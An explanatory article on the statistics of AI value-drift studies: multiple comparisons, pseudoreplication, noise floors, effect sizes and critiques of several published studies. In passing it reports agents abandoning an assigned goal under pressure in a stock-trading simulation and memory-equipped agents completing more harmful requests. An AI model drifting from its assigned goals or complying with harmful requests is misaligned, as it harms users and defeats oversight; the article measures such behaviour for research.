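# Multiple comparisons and preregistration in studies of AI value drift

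## What does a value-drift study measure, and what is a false finding in one?

In AI research, value drift is a lasting change, relative to a baseline, in the values that an AI agent states or acts on. Researchers look for it by asking an agent the same questions before and after a period of use and comparing the answers. Because nobody knows beforehand which values will change, they often track dozens, and each one they add makes it more likely that some score will shift by luck. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. It gets worse when researchers choose a test after seeing the data, because they can often find one that gives a striking result. Preregistration, a dated and fixed record of hypotheses and methods made before the data exist, is meant to limit such choices.

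### Agents, memory and goals

In this literature, an agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. Many agents also keep a memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. After each task, the system writes a short summary of what happened and stores it. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the most relevant summaries (three at each step, in the paper's experiments) and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, so any drift in such an agent comes from the text it reads and can last only as long as the memory does.

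The simplest version of the measurement has one goal and one score. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a stock portfolio under a standing instruction, such as minimising its companies' carbon emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pushed it towards profit instead. Every stock suited one goal or the other, so the share of the budget spent on the right stocks showed how closely the agent followed its instruction. Each run under pressure had a baseline run without it, and the researchers used 20 random seeds. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plainly worded instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions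 as the assigned goal.

When an agent did better under pressure than in its baseline run, Arike and colleagues recorded a zero instead of a negative number before averaging, because movement towards the assigned goal is not a safety concern. Under this rule, chance can raise the average but never lower it. If paired runs differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average score would be about 0.04 even with no drift. That 0.04 would be the measure's noise floor, the apparent change it shows when the agent has not changed. In this environment the floor was probably very low, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored exactly zero on this measure in all 240 of its goal-switching runs.

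### What goes into a battery

Researchers can score an agent against a goal it was assigned, but they have no such standard for its values. They mostly use a battery, which is a set of measures that they give to every agent. Each measure is one tracked quantity, and each question or task that contributes to it is a probe. Three kinds of measure are common.

Value scales come from psychology. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. Averaging the relevant items gives a score for each of 19 values. In a probe of this style, an agent might read about someone who cares a great deal about living in safe surroundings, then rate how similar it is to that person. Standard scoring then expresses each value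 relative to the respondent's own average, so one value cannot rise without others falling.

Persona traits are usually the "Big Five" of personality research: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, gave a 44-item inventory to 100 simulated personas before and after life events such as a promotion or a divorce. In a typical probe, the agent rates from 1 to 5 how much it agrees that it is talkative.

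Refusal categories record what an agent declines to do. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts unsafe requests into 44 categories of ten requests each, and gives "Write a racist tweet" as an example of a request that most models refuse. It counts a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even when it opens with an apology, and as a refusal otherwise. The measure is the share of requests refused. In a single pass through a category's ten requests, one changed answer moves that share by ten percentage points, which looks like a sizeable shift.

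The running example is a hypothetical study with a battery of 60 measures: 20 values, 15 persona traits and 25 refusal categories. The researchers score every agent on all of them at baseline and again after four weeks of ordinary work. Forty agents accumulate memory over those weeks. Another forty, the reference arm, run on the same model and do the same work but start every task with an empty memory.

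A reference arm is needed because scores change even without the influence being tested. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored preferences, such as a user's impatience or concern with cost, would affect an agent's tool settings on tasks where those preferences did not apply. With these memories, the settings got worse at a rate of 0.38 to 0.83, depending on the model. With neutral memories the rate was still 0.05 to 0.12, and without a reference arm researchers would have attributed that part to the preferences too.

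### Testing one measure

Suppose the average score on one of the sixty measures, the value scale for security, rises by 0.30 points among the agents with memory and by 0.10 points in the reference arm. The difference between the arms is then 0.20 points. In both arms, individual agents' changes have a standard deviation of 0.40 points.

The null hypothesis is that memory makes no difference to the average change. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as 0.20, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. Here a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.03. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this is not a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes it is. Researchers declare a finding when the p-value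 is below the significance level, a cut-off they have to fix in advance. The usual choice is 0.05, so this result would count as drift.

Cohen's d, the most common measure of effect size, divides a difference by a standard deviation. Here, d is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, by convention a medium effect. If the agents' baseline scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 and the researchers divided by that instead, the same data would give a d of 0.25. For comparison, *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored user memories alter a model's reasoning, puts the effect of persona cues at a d of roughly 0.35 to 0.98. These values are not directly comparable with those from research on people, because language models often vary less in their answers than people do, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d.

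The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38 points. A test at the 0.05 level would not reject any difference in this range, and intervals built this way contain the true difference 95% of the time when the assumptions hold. The drift in security could therefore be anywhere from negligible to nearly 0.4 points.

Power is the probability that the study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With forty agents in each arm and a true d of 0.5, power is about 60%, so the study would miss about four in ten real drifts of that size. Reaching the usual 80% would take 64 agents per arm.

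### What counts as one observation

That calculation used eighty numbers, one change score for each agent. But if every agent answers ten questions about security five times each, one round of testing yields 4,000 responses, which an analyst could mistakenly treat as 4,000 independent observations.

An agent's fifty answers are not independent. If the agent stored a note about a data breach in its first week, it may draw on that note whenever a question touches on security, and its answers will lean the same way. Treating repeated readings as separate subjects is called pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, illustrate it with mice. A researcher who wants to know whether males have heavier brains can weigh five male and five female brains once, or one of each five times. Both plans produce ten numbers,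 but the second can't show whether the sexes differ. Lazic and colleagues found pseudoreplication in 46% of the animal studies they sampled.

The design effect, a formula from survey statistics that *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of cultural values in language models, measures how much correlation between responses inflates the variance of an estimate. It equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of responses per agent and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same agent. With fifty responses per agent and a modest ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. The 4,000 responses then carry as much information as about 370 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the correlation is too small by a factor of 3.3. For just one of the 60 measures, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about 55% of the time.

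The remedy is for the researchers to average each agent's responses into one score per round and compare agents. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), this gives the same result as more complex multilevel models when every agent answers the same number of questions.

The agent is not always the right unit, though. Lazic and colleagues give the rule that "sample size is where you randomise". If the researchers wrote a single four-week history and copied it into forty agents, they would have forty measurements of one history and could not separate the effect of having a memory from the effect of that particular memory. If the claim is about language models in general, forty agents running on one model are a sample of one.

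### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose the study, correctly analysed, reports that memory made its agents care more about security. This finding could be false because the difference arose by chance, because it was an artefact of the measurement, or because the study mislabelled a real change in something else as a change in how much the agents care about security.

Chance is the familiar source of error. Wang and colleagues gave their personality inventory twice with no life event in between, and trait scores still moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model, compared with 0.100 to 0.237 after an event and a period of reflection on it. Memory may add to the noise. *Elder-Sim* (2026), a study of simulated elderly patients, found that memory alone did little for the consistency of a persona, and suggests that more retrievable material gives an agent more ways to answer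 the same question. Random movement of this kind will sometimes produce a difference between the arms, and at a significance level of 0.05 about three of the sixty measures would show drift even if memory had changed nothing. Each of these would be a false finding in the strict sense, a drift declared on a measure whose null hypothesis is true. Of the three errors, this is the only one that corrections for multiple tests address. They require stronger evidence from each measure as the number of tests grows, and they rely on each p-value being sound.

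An artefact is a difference that the measuring procedure itself creates, and it recurs whenever someone repeats the procedure. Companies update their models without notice, and an update in the second week could move every score in the battery. A researcher who simply compared scores before and after would count the change as drift. The reference arm controls for updates, which reach both arms, but not for prompt length, because only the agents with memory have notes in their prompts. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the notes with padding of equal length. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of requests before it had any memory, 51% with notes from harmless past work, and 38% with padding, so length explains almost none of the rise. On household tasks the figures were 21.2%, 27.9% and 23.4%. Padding alone reproduced about a third of that rise,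 though a gap of two points could be due to chance.

The wording of instructions can do the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) returned to the stock-trading simulation with newer models and found almost no drift under the original kind of pressure. Some models drifted when they took over a run from a weaker agent that had already strayed, but GPT-5-mini's drift disappeared once the instructions stated that the budget included stocks already in the portfolio. A correction for multiple tests would not have caught this. Testing more agents makes an artefact look more convincing because it shrinks the p-value, and a small p-value does not show which assumption failed.

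The remaining error is to misinterpret a real change. When Zhao and colleagues read household tasks on which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, they attributed 26.5% of GPT-4o's cases and 38.9% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's mainly to format. The notes had shown the agent how to format its output, so it could finish tasks it had previously failed. The agent did act unsafely more often, but "weaker values" would be a poor description of those cases. A fall in refusals can also be misread. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it accumulated memory, while its rate of harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a harmful result, so a study that tracked only refusals would have overstated the harm.

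Questionnaires are especially prone to this error. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' value rankings on a standard questionnaire with the rankings implied by the answers those models were likely to give to real users' queries. The average correlation was 0.31, against 0.74 between two versions of the questionnaire. They explain the gap by noting that questionnaire items reveal what they measure, which lets a model answer in a socially desirable way. Wang and colleagues found an even weaker link for change, with correlations between shifts in trait scores and shifts in concrete choices ranging from 0.003 to 0.105. A rise in the security score is therefore good evidence that the agent answers security questions differently. Researchers would also need to see the change in the agent's choices before calling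 it a change in values, and adjusting the p-value cannot provide that evidence.

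## How many false drifts will a battery of sixty measures produce?

A test at significance level α has probability α of falsely detecting drift on an unaffected measure, so m such tests produce m × α false drifts on average. If memory changed nothing in the running example, the 60 tests at α = 0.05 would produce three false drifts on average.

The chance of at least one false drift depends on how the measures are related. If the m measures are independent, each has probability α of showing a false drift, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. At α = 0.05, this is more than half with 14 measures and about 95% with sixty. About 88% of studies with sixty independent measures would find between one and five false drifts, so a study that reports four shifted measures out of sixty has found about as many as chance would produce.

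A study can also report false drifts alongside real ones. If memory shifted ten of the measures by half a standard deviation, the study, with 60% power, would detect about six of them. The other fifty measures would add 2.5 false drifts on average, so about three in ten of the reported drifts would be false.

### Checkpoints, models and subgroups

In these formulas, m is the number of tests, and researchers can test one measure many times. If they compare the two arms every week for four weeks instead of only at the end, sixty measures give 240 tests and 12 false drifts on average. Repeating the experiment on three models gives 720 tests and 36 false drifts. Analysing coding agents and customer-service agents separately doubles both numbers, to 1,440 and 72.

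Repeated checkpoints can also make a fluke look lasting, because every weekly change is measured from the same baseline round. If the agents with memory happened to score low on security in that round, all four weekly changes will look like rises. When every round is equally noisy, any two weekly changes have a correlation of 0.5. An unaffected measure then has about a 16% chance of showing drift in at least one week, compared with 19% if the weeks were independent. The 12 false findings would fall on about nine measures, some of which would seem to have drifted in several weeks.

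The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of models, and four models already make six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of at least one false positive among six pairs at 26% if the tests are independent, and at about 19% in a simulation.

### False drifts that arrive together

The measures in a battery overlap. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models. A single weighted combination of the scores accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, the same figure you would get if every pair of questionnaires correlated at about 0.46. Changes within one agent over time may be more or less closely correlated than these differences between models, but they are unlikely to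 be independent.

The average number of false drifts is three whether or not the measures are correlated, because it is the sum of sixty 5% chances. Correlation does change how the false drifts are spread across studies. The table shows the results for sixty unaffected measures when every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between measures | Average false drifts | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
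|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

In the bottom row, all sixty measures are effectively the same measure, so a study finds either no drift or sixty drifts. The middle row describes a more realistic case, and one more likely to mislead. A third of studies would find no drift, but about one in twelve would find ten or more drifts, nearly all in the same direction.

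Such a cluster can easily be mistaken for a change of character. Plisiecki and colleagues found a component that was strongly related to questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and emotion regulation. They interpret it partly as a model's readiness to attribute inner experience to itself. If the agents with memory were slightly readier to do so by chance, their scores would differ on all of these questionnaires. Researchers might then describe the agents as more emotional and cite the agreement between scales as confirmation, although the same chance fluctuation had shifted all the scores.

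A shared instrument can have the same effect. If one AI model grades the answers in all 25 refusal categories, any bias it has can affect all 25 results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased AI graders in comparisons where no real difference existed. Tests on their raw scores gave false positives about 37% of the time, even when the graders' agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

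### When researchers understate the noise

The count of three false drifts assumes that each test's actual false-positive rate is 5%. Pseudoreplication raises that rate, which increases the number of false drifts in the battery.

Suppose the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between responses from the same agent, is 0.1 instead of the 0.2 assumed earlier. With fifty responses per agent, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9, so the true standard error is √5.9, or about 2.4, times the one the analyst calculates. The analyst declares drift when a difference exceeds 1.96 calculated standard errors, which is only 0.81 true standard errors. Chance produces a difference that large 42% of the time, so about 25 false drifts would be expected over sixty measures instead of three. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.01, which few researchers would notice, raises the false-positive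 rate to 11%.

Asking each agent more questions does not help. The effective number of independent responses per agent can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which is ten in this example, while the error in the calculated standard error keeps growing. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), AI models rated the same item ten times. The ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Questions written from a common template raise the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 3.4 for a correlation of 0.1 and 25 prompts per template, which would reduce 1,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 290.

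Agents can be clustered as well. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave a short personality questionnaire to copies of one model before and after thirty rounds of conversation in groups of eight. They argue that each group is one observation because its agents share a history. In one scenario, some agents received a private briefing and then conversed, while others did neither. The p-value for the difference in personality drift between these two sets of agents was 0.002 with agents as the unit of analysis and 0.0545 with groups.

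Their estimates of the correlation within groups are less decisive. They ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, and the highest came from a condition in which the agents never talked to each other. With five to eight groups per condition, such estimates are very noisy, so the case for counting groups rather than agents rests mainly on the design of the experiment. If the true correlation were 0.129, treating the eight agents in a group as independent would raise the false-positive rate to about 16%, or about nine false drifts in sixty measures.

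*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for standard errors that allow for clustering in language-model evaluations, but the usual formulas work poorly with few clusters. According to *GYROval*, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters, which would produce about five to seven false drifts among the sixty measures. The eighty agents in the running example would be enough clusters, but ten teams of eight would be too few.

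### How often an unchanged agent changes its answer

Researchers sometimes count how often an agent changes its answer to the same question at follow-up, instead of comparing averages. Suppose an agent answers yes with probability p each time it sees the question, whatever it answered before. The chance of a yes followed by a no is p(1 − p), and the chance of a no followed by a yes is the same, so the expected flip rate without drift, or noise floor, is 2p(1 − p). For an item that the agent answers one way 90% of the time, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

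In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured the floor by running clinical agents repeatedly on sixteen invented patient cases. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances, a decision for which the agent had no stated criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a floor measured on one model is a poor guide to another's.

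Researchers can reduce disagreement between runs by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. This removed all disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but the answers of a model they reached through a company's servers still varied between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which also used the most probable word throughout, 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed from one run to the next. This is probably because servers process requests in varying batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

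It is easy to attribute a changed answer to the wrong cause without measuring how often a model's answers change when the same question is repeated. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examined how the order of the options affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Reordering the options changed a closed model's answers about as often as repeating the identical question.

The flip rate is also a poor detector of real change. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that if the probability of an answer shifts by δ, the expected flip rate is the average of the floors before and after the shift, plus δ². Suppose an agent's chance of refusing a request falls from 90% to 80%. The floors are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, and the expected flip rate is 26%, so a real change of ten percentage points adds only one point to the average floor. If the chance rises from 80% to 90%, the expected flip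 rate is again 26%, which is below the baseline floor of 32%. If an agent refuses half the time at baseline, the expected flip rate is 50% whatever its later behaviour. Comparing the share of refusals before and after avoids these problems because it preserves the direction of the change.

Any score that ignores the direction of change has a similar noise floor. Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in five personality traits, so random movements could not cancel out. Of 48 agents that had no briefing and no conversation between the two questionnaires, only six had the same trait scores both times. The average drift across these 48 agents was 60% to 70% of the average for agents that had a briefing and thirty rounds of conversation.

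### Why the largest change is usually exaggerated

Papers tend to lead with the measure that moved most. Its estimated change is usually too large, because chance is likely to have inflated the largest of sixty estimates.

In the running example, if every measure is as noisy as the security scale, each difference between the arms has a standard error of about 0.09 points. If the measures are also independent and nothing has drifted, the largest of the sixty differences will typically be about 0.23 points, a Cohen's d of nearly 0.6. That is larger than the 0.20-point difference in security that counted as drift. The probability that at least one of the sixty differences will reach 0.20 points by chance is about 80%.

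Researchers who report only significant drifts will also overestimate the real ones. Suppose memory raises a score by 0.10 points. The study would detect this about one time in five, because an estimate must reach about 0.18 points to be significant. The significant estimates would average about 0.23 points, more than twice the true effect. A new sample of agents would give an unbiased estimate, so researchers who repeat such a study should expect a smaller effect even if the drift is real.

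Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a case of this kind. After six runs per model, the models they tested seemed to form two groups according to which clinical decisions were least stable. After four more runs for five of the six models, the correlation within one group fell from 0.89 to 0.83, and two of the correlations within the other fell from 0.85 to 0.70 and from 0.68 to 0.52. They withdrew the claim that the models formed two groups.

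### Comparing identical groups

Researchers can measure a battery's false-positive rate directly by comparing two groups of agents that differ only by chance. Software companies call this an A/A test. In the running example, researchers would put two reference arms through the same four weeks and apply the full analysis, and any drift they found would be false.

In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) repeatedly split each coding agent's runs at random into two halves and compared the halves on six measures of how the agent works, such as the number of actions it takes and how often it runs tests. They report false-positive rates of 6.0% to 6.6% for single measures, a little above the nominal 5%. At least one of the six measures differed in 30.5% of splits, at least two in 6.4% and at least three in 0.78%. If the six had been independent,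 with a false-positive rate of 6.3% each, three or more would have differed in only about 0.4% of splits. One would expect this excess from correlated measures.

A few dozen comparisons are too few to estimate a test's false-positive rate precisely. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), 3 of 52 comparisons between identical agents were significant at the 5% level, close to the expected 2.6. But even if the 52 comparisons had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

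Shuffling existing data is an easier way to get many comparisons. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests an automated search for the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong. The researchers shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern the search found was false. With one setting, the search reported at least one pattern in 22.6% of shuffles on a benchmark of long documents. In a drift study, researchers could randomly reassign the eighty agents to the two arms thousands of times and count the significant measures each time. Because each agent's sixty scores stay together, shuffling preserves the correlations between measures. If 8% of shuffles produce ten or more significant measures, then finding ten in the real data is weak evidence of a change in character.

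Shuffling cannot reveal a difference in how the researchers ran the two arms. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compares some groups of runs made at least a day apart, on a service that offered no fixed version of its model. A change to the model in between could have shifted every score in the later group, and the researchers could not rule this out. Comparing two identical groups would expose such a problem only if their schedules differed in the same way as those of the real arms. Running both arms at the same time, with their tasks interleaved, is safer.

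## How many comparisons do published drift studies make?

Published drift studies can make as many comparisons as the hypothetical study with sixty measures, and some make several times more. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether working conditions change agents' political attitudes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how debate, persuasion and reading change models' answers. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) estimated how readily agents adopt values that other agents express. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) followed simulated people through repeated conversations.

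| Study | What the researchers could compare | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | 3 models × 4 working conditions × 6 attitudes | 72 |
| Geng and colleagues | 4 models × 6 kinds of conversation × 3 measures, plus 4 models × 14 texts × 5 measures of change after reading or research | 352 |
| Liu and colleagues | 56 values × 8 combinations of model, persona and input | 448 |
| Atif and colleagues | 3 models × 15 possible predictors of whether an agent expresses its assigned values | 45 |

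These are minimum counts of possible comparisons, and the researchers did not run a significance test on each. For example, the working-conditions study had four versions of pay, so comparing each unequal version with equal pay would raise the 72 to 108. At the 5% level, 72 tests would produce 3.6 false findings on average if nothing had changed. Imas and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Atif and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues mainly rank their estimates instead of testing them, which creates a related problem.

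### Effects that chance cannot explain

Imas and colleagues ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document as a member of a four-person team. A manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents and made the others revise adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong with it. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and the threat of replacement, and then surveyed every agent on six political attitudes.

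Agents with the repetitive work had less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was small in absolute terms, about 2% to 5% of a scale from 1 to 7, but Cohen's d for Sonnet was about −0.6. If Sonnet's shift was 5%, or 0.3 points, the standard deviation of its answers was only about 0.5 points.

Chance is not a plausible explanation. The study had five runs, three of them with Sonnet. If the runs were equally large, each had 736 sessions, and a d of −0.6 in just one of them would be about eight standard errors from zero. Searching through 72 comparisons, or even thousands, would not produce a difference that large by chance. The agents with easy work also served as a reference arm.

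The result could still be an artefact, or a real change mislabelled as value drift. Agents given repetitive work had several more rounds of text in their prompts. A third group with equally long but friendly revisions would have shown whether length mattered. Imas and colleagues also describe the agents as, in a sense, playing a role, and found clear signs in some of the agents' writing that they had identified their situation as a study. The agents may simply have been completing a familiar story about a badly treated worker.

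The reading experiment by Geng and colleagues has an equally convincing pattern. Models answered political questions, read up to 80,000 words by one author, and answered again. On a 100-point scale of agreement, Grok 4 moved by 10.4 to 56.3 points after each of seven conservative texts, and by −1.0 to 1.2 points after each of seven progressive ones. Every conservative text also produced a larger shift than every progressive text in GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. If the type of text made no difference, the probability that all seven conservative texts would rank above all seven progressive ones in a given model would be 1 in 3,432.

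This comparison is informative because unreliable answers would affect the results for both types of text. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models started out leaning progressive and so had more room to move toward conservative views. But they measured the change immediately after the reading, so the experiment does not show that it lasts.

In the simulated societies of Atif and colleagues, an agent's communication style was the most consistent predictor of whether it expressed its assigned values. The researchers gave each agent a value profile from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and randomly assigned it one of four styles. A persuasive style raised the odds that an agent would fail to express its assigned values by a factor of 3.3 in two models and 5.0 in the third, with p-values below 0.001 in all three. Multiple comparisons do not threaten a result this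 strong, but an AI model judged the agents' values from their conversations, and it may have been less able to recognise values in argumentative text.

### Effects found in only one model

Repetitive work also made Sonnet more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to think that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. Imas and colleagues did not find these differences in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, and present the differences as specific to Sonnet.

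These four effects are weaker evidence than the drop in legitimacy. They all come from the same survey, and a disgruntled tone could shift every attitude at once, so they are not four independent confirmations. It would be useful to check whether each effect appears separately in all three Sonnet runs.

The claim that the effects are specific to Sonnet is weaker still, because Sonnet had three runs and the other models had one each. Suppose repetitive work shifted an attitude by a d of 0.12 in all three models. If all the runs were the same size, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the shift in Sonnet and a 37% chance in each of the others. About one time in three, the effect would be significant only in Sonnet, despite being the same in every model. Larger effects would be harder to explain this way. To show that models differ, researchers need to test the difference directly,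 because a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another are not enough.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a November 2026 audit of AI agents, handles a similar pattern better. A memory identifying the user as a Republican shifted the first three sources that agents cited to the right by an average of 0.12 points (adjusted p < 0.001). The estimate was positive in all six models but significant in only two, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The average across models and the consistent direction of the estimates suggest a more general effect that is hard to detect in one model at a time. Someone who saw only the two significant results might conclude that the other four models were immune.

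The regressions by Atif and colleagues contain a clearer case of probable false findings. For each of three models, they tested whether twelve demographic features, such as age, religion and occupation, predicted an agent's faithfulness to its assigned values. That makes 36 tests, which would produce 1.8 false findings on average if demographics had no effect. The researchers report three significant features, each in a different model:

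| Model | Feature | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Economic status | below 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gender | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o | Cultural region | 0.041 |

Among 36 tests of features with no effect, on average about 1.5 would have a p-value of 0.041 or lower, and about 0.5 would have one of 0.015 or lower. The results for gender and region are therefore close to what chance would produce, and neither should count as a finding without a replication. The result for economic status is more credible, because on average only about 0.04 tests would reach 0.001 by chance.

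### Changed answers without a noise floor

In the best-known result from Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate. The researchers ran each of 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas three times. The model chose between two opposing statements before and after the debate, and the percentage is the share of choices that changed. Geng and colleagues do not report how often a model changes its choice when asked again without a debate, so it is unknown how much of the change is noise.

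The rate at which models switch answers without a debate could be high for these items. The researchers asked for dilemmas without an obviously correct answer and told the models not to hedge, so an undecided model still had to pick a side. They also selected items on which models took opposing positions. Suppose a model would accept a certain query only one time in ten, but happened to accept it when the researchers were choosing items. It would appear to disagree with a model that always refuses. If that answer also served as its baseline, the model would have a 90% chance of refusing the next time, even without a debate.

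Debate probably did change many of GPT-5's answers, but nobody can say how much of the 54.7% it accounts for. On a separate scale of agreement, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side after the debate, but a model that answered 20 or 80 at random would move 30 points on average and change half of its choices. GPT-5 is unlikely to be that erratic. When the other model used one of five specific persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed 60.8% to 72.7% of its choices, more than the 50% that repeating a question could change on average if the baseline answers were also newly generated.

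The noise floor could explain much more for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that changed 24.4% of its choices after debate and between 22.8% and 24.4% after each kind of persuasion. A model that changed about a quarter of its answers after any conversation, or after none, would produce the same numbers. Such a rate is plausible, since the highest average floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in their clinical agents was 23.7%.

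The political questions provide a rough substitute for a reference arm. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated choices on average when it researched the fourteen texts online instead of reading them at length. That figure includes random changes, so their rate on these questions can hardly be much higher. The 31.4% change after GPT-5 read *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme, is therefore far too large to be noise.

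After research, five of the six models changed their actions more often than their stated beliefs, but only two did after reading. GPT-5's actions implied a different political position in 10.1% of cases after reading and 9.9% after research, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in 25.6% and 23.6%. Geng and colleagues conclude that models may change their behaviour without changing their stated beliefs. A simpler possibility is that actions are a noisier measure for some models, especially since another AI model judged which position each action implied. Noise alone cannot explain Grok 4's results after reading, because 59.0% to 70.3% of its actions changed after four of the conservative texts, compared with 10.3% to 23.1% after the progressive ones.

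The significance tests in the paper do not make up for its missing baseline, which is the share of answers that change when the model has read nothing or something irrelevant. In one set of tests, Geng and colleagues checked whether the average share of changed answers was greater than zero, and obtained p-values from 0.0001 to 0.026 for four models. But random changes alone would make that share greater than zero, so it should be compared with the baseline instead.

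Nine other tests compared GPT-5 with Claude and the persuasion techniques with one another. Six were significant, with p-values of 0.0085 or less, so the number of tests is not a serious concern, but generalising from them is. The reported effect sizes are consistent with an analysis that treats the three runs as the subjects, and all three runs used the same 60 items. The tests can show that the differences would probably recur with those items, but a claim about moral beliefs in general would require new items.

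### How the definition changes the drift rate

Atif and colleagues used two definitions of drift on the same conversations. An AI judge placed each agent on two five-position scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression. The middle position on each scale was "balanced". A balanced position counts as a departure from an assigned value under the strict definition but as compatible with it under the lenient one. An agent that began by leaning traditional, as assigned, and ended up balanced would have drifted only under the strict definition.

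| Model | Strict drift rate | Lenient drift rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The strict rates are roughly two to four times as high as the lenient ones, and the choice of definition also affects comparisons between models. An approximate test of the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o, with about 1,200 agents per model, gives a p-value of 0.003 under the strict definition and 0.6 under the lenient one. Gemma drifts more than GPT-4o under either definition. Atif and colleagues report both sets of rates, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the definition.

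The choice of baseline matters even more. The researchers measured drift from the values that agents expressed in their first two conversations. By then, more than half of each model's agents already failed the strict test of faithfulness to their assigned profiles. If the researchers had used those profiles as the baseline, they could have reported that most agents changed their values, even though many had never expressed the assigned values.

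Errors by the judge could raise or lower the drift rates. Its agreement with two human annotators was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect, and random errors would create apparent drift. But the judge rated an agent's first two conversations and its whole history in a single response, which may have made the two ratings more likely to match. The whole history also included the first two conversations, about a third of the average agent's total, and this overlap would hide some real change. Rates of a few per cent are too small to interpret closely without knowing how often the judge changes its rating of the same text.

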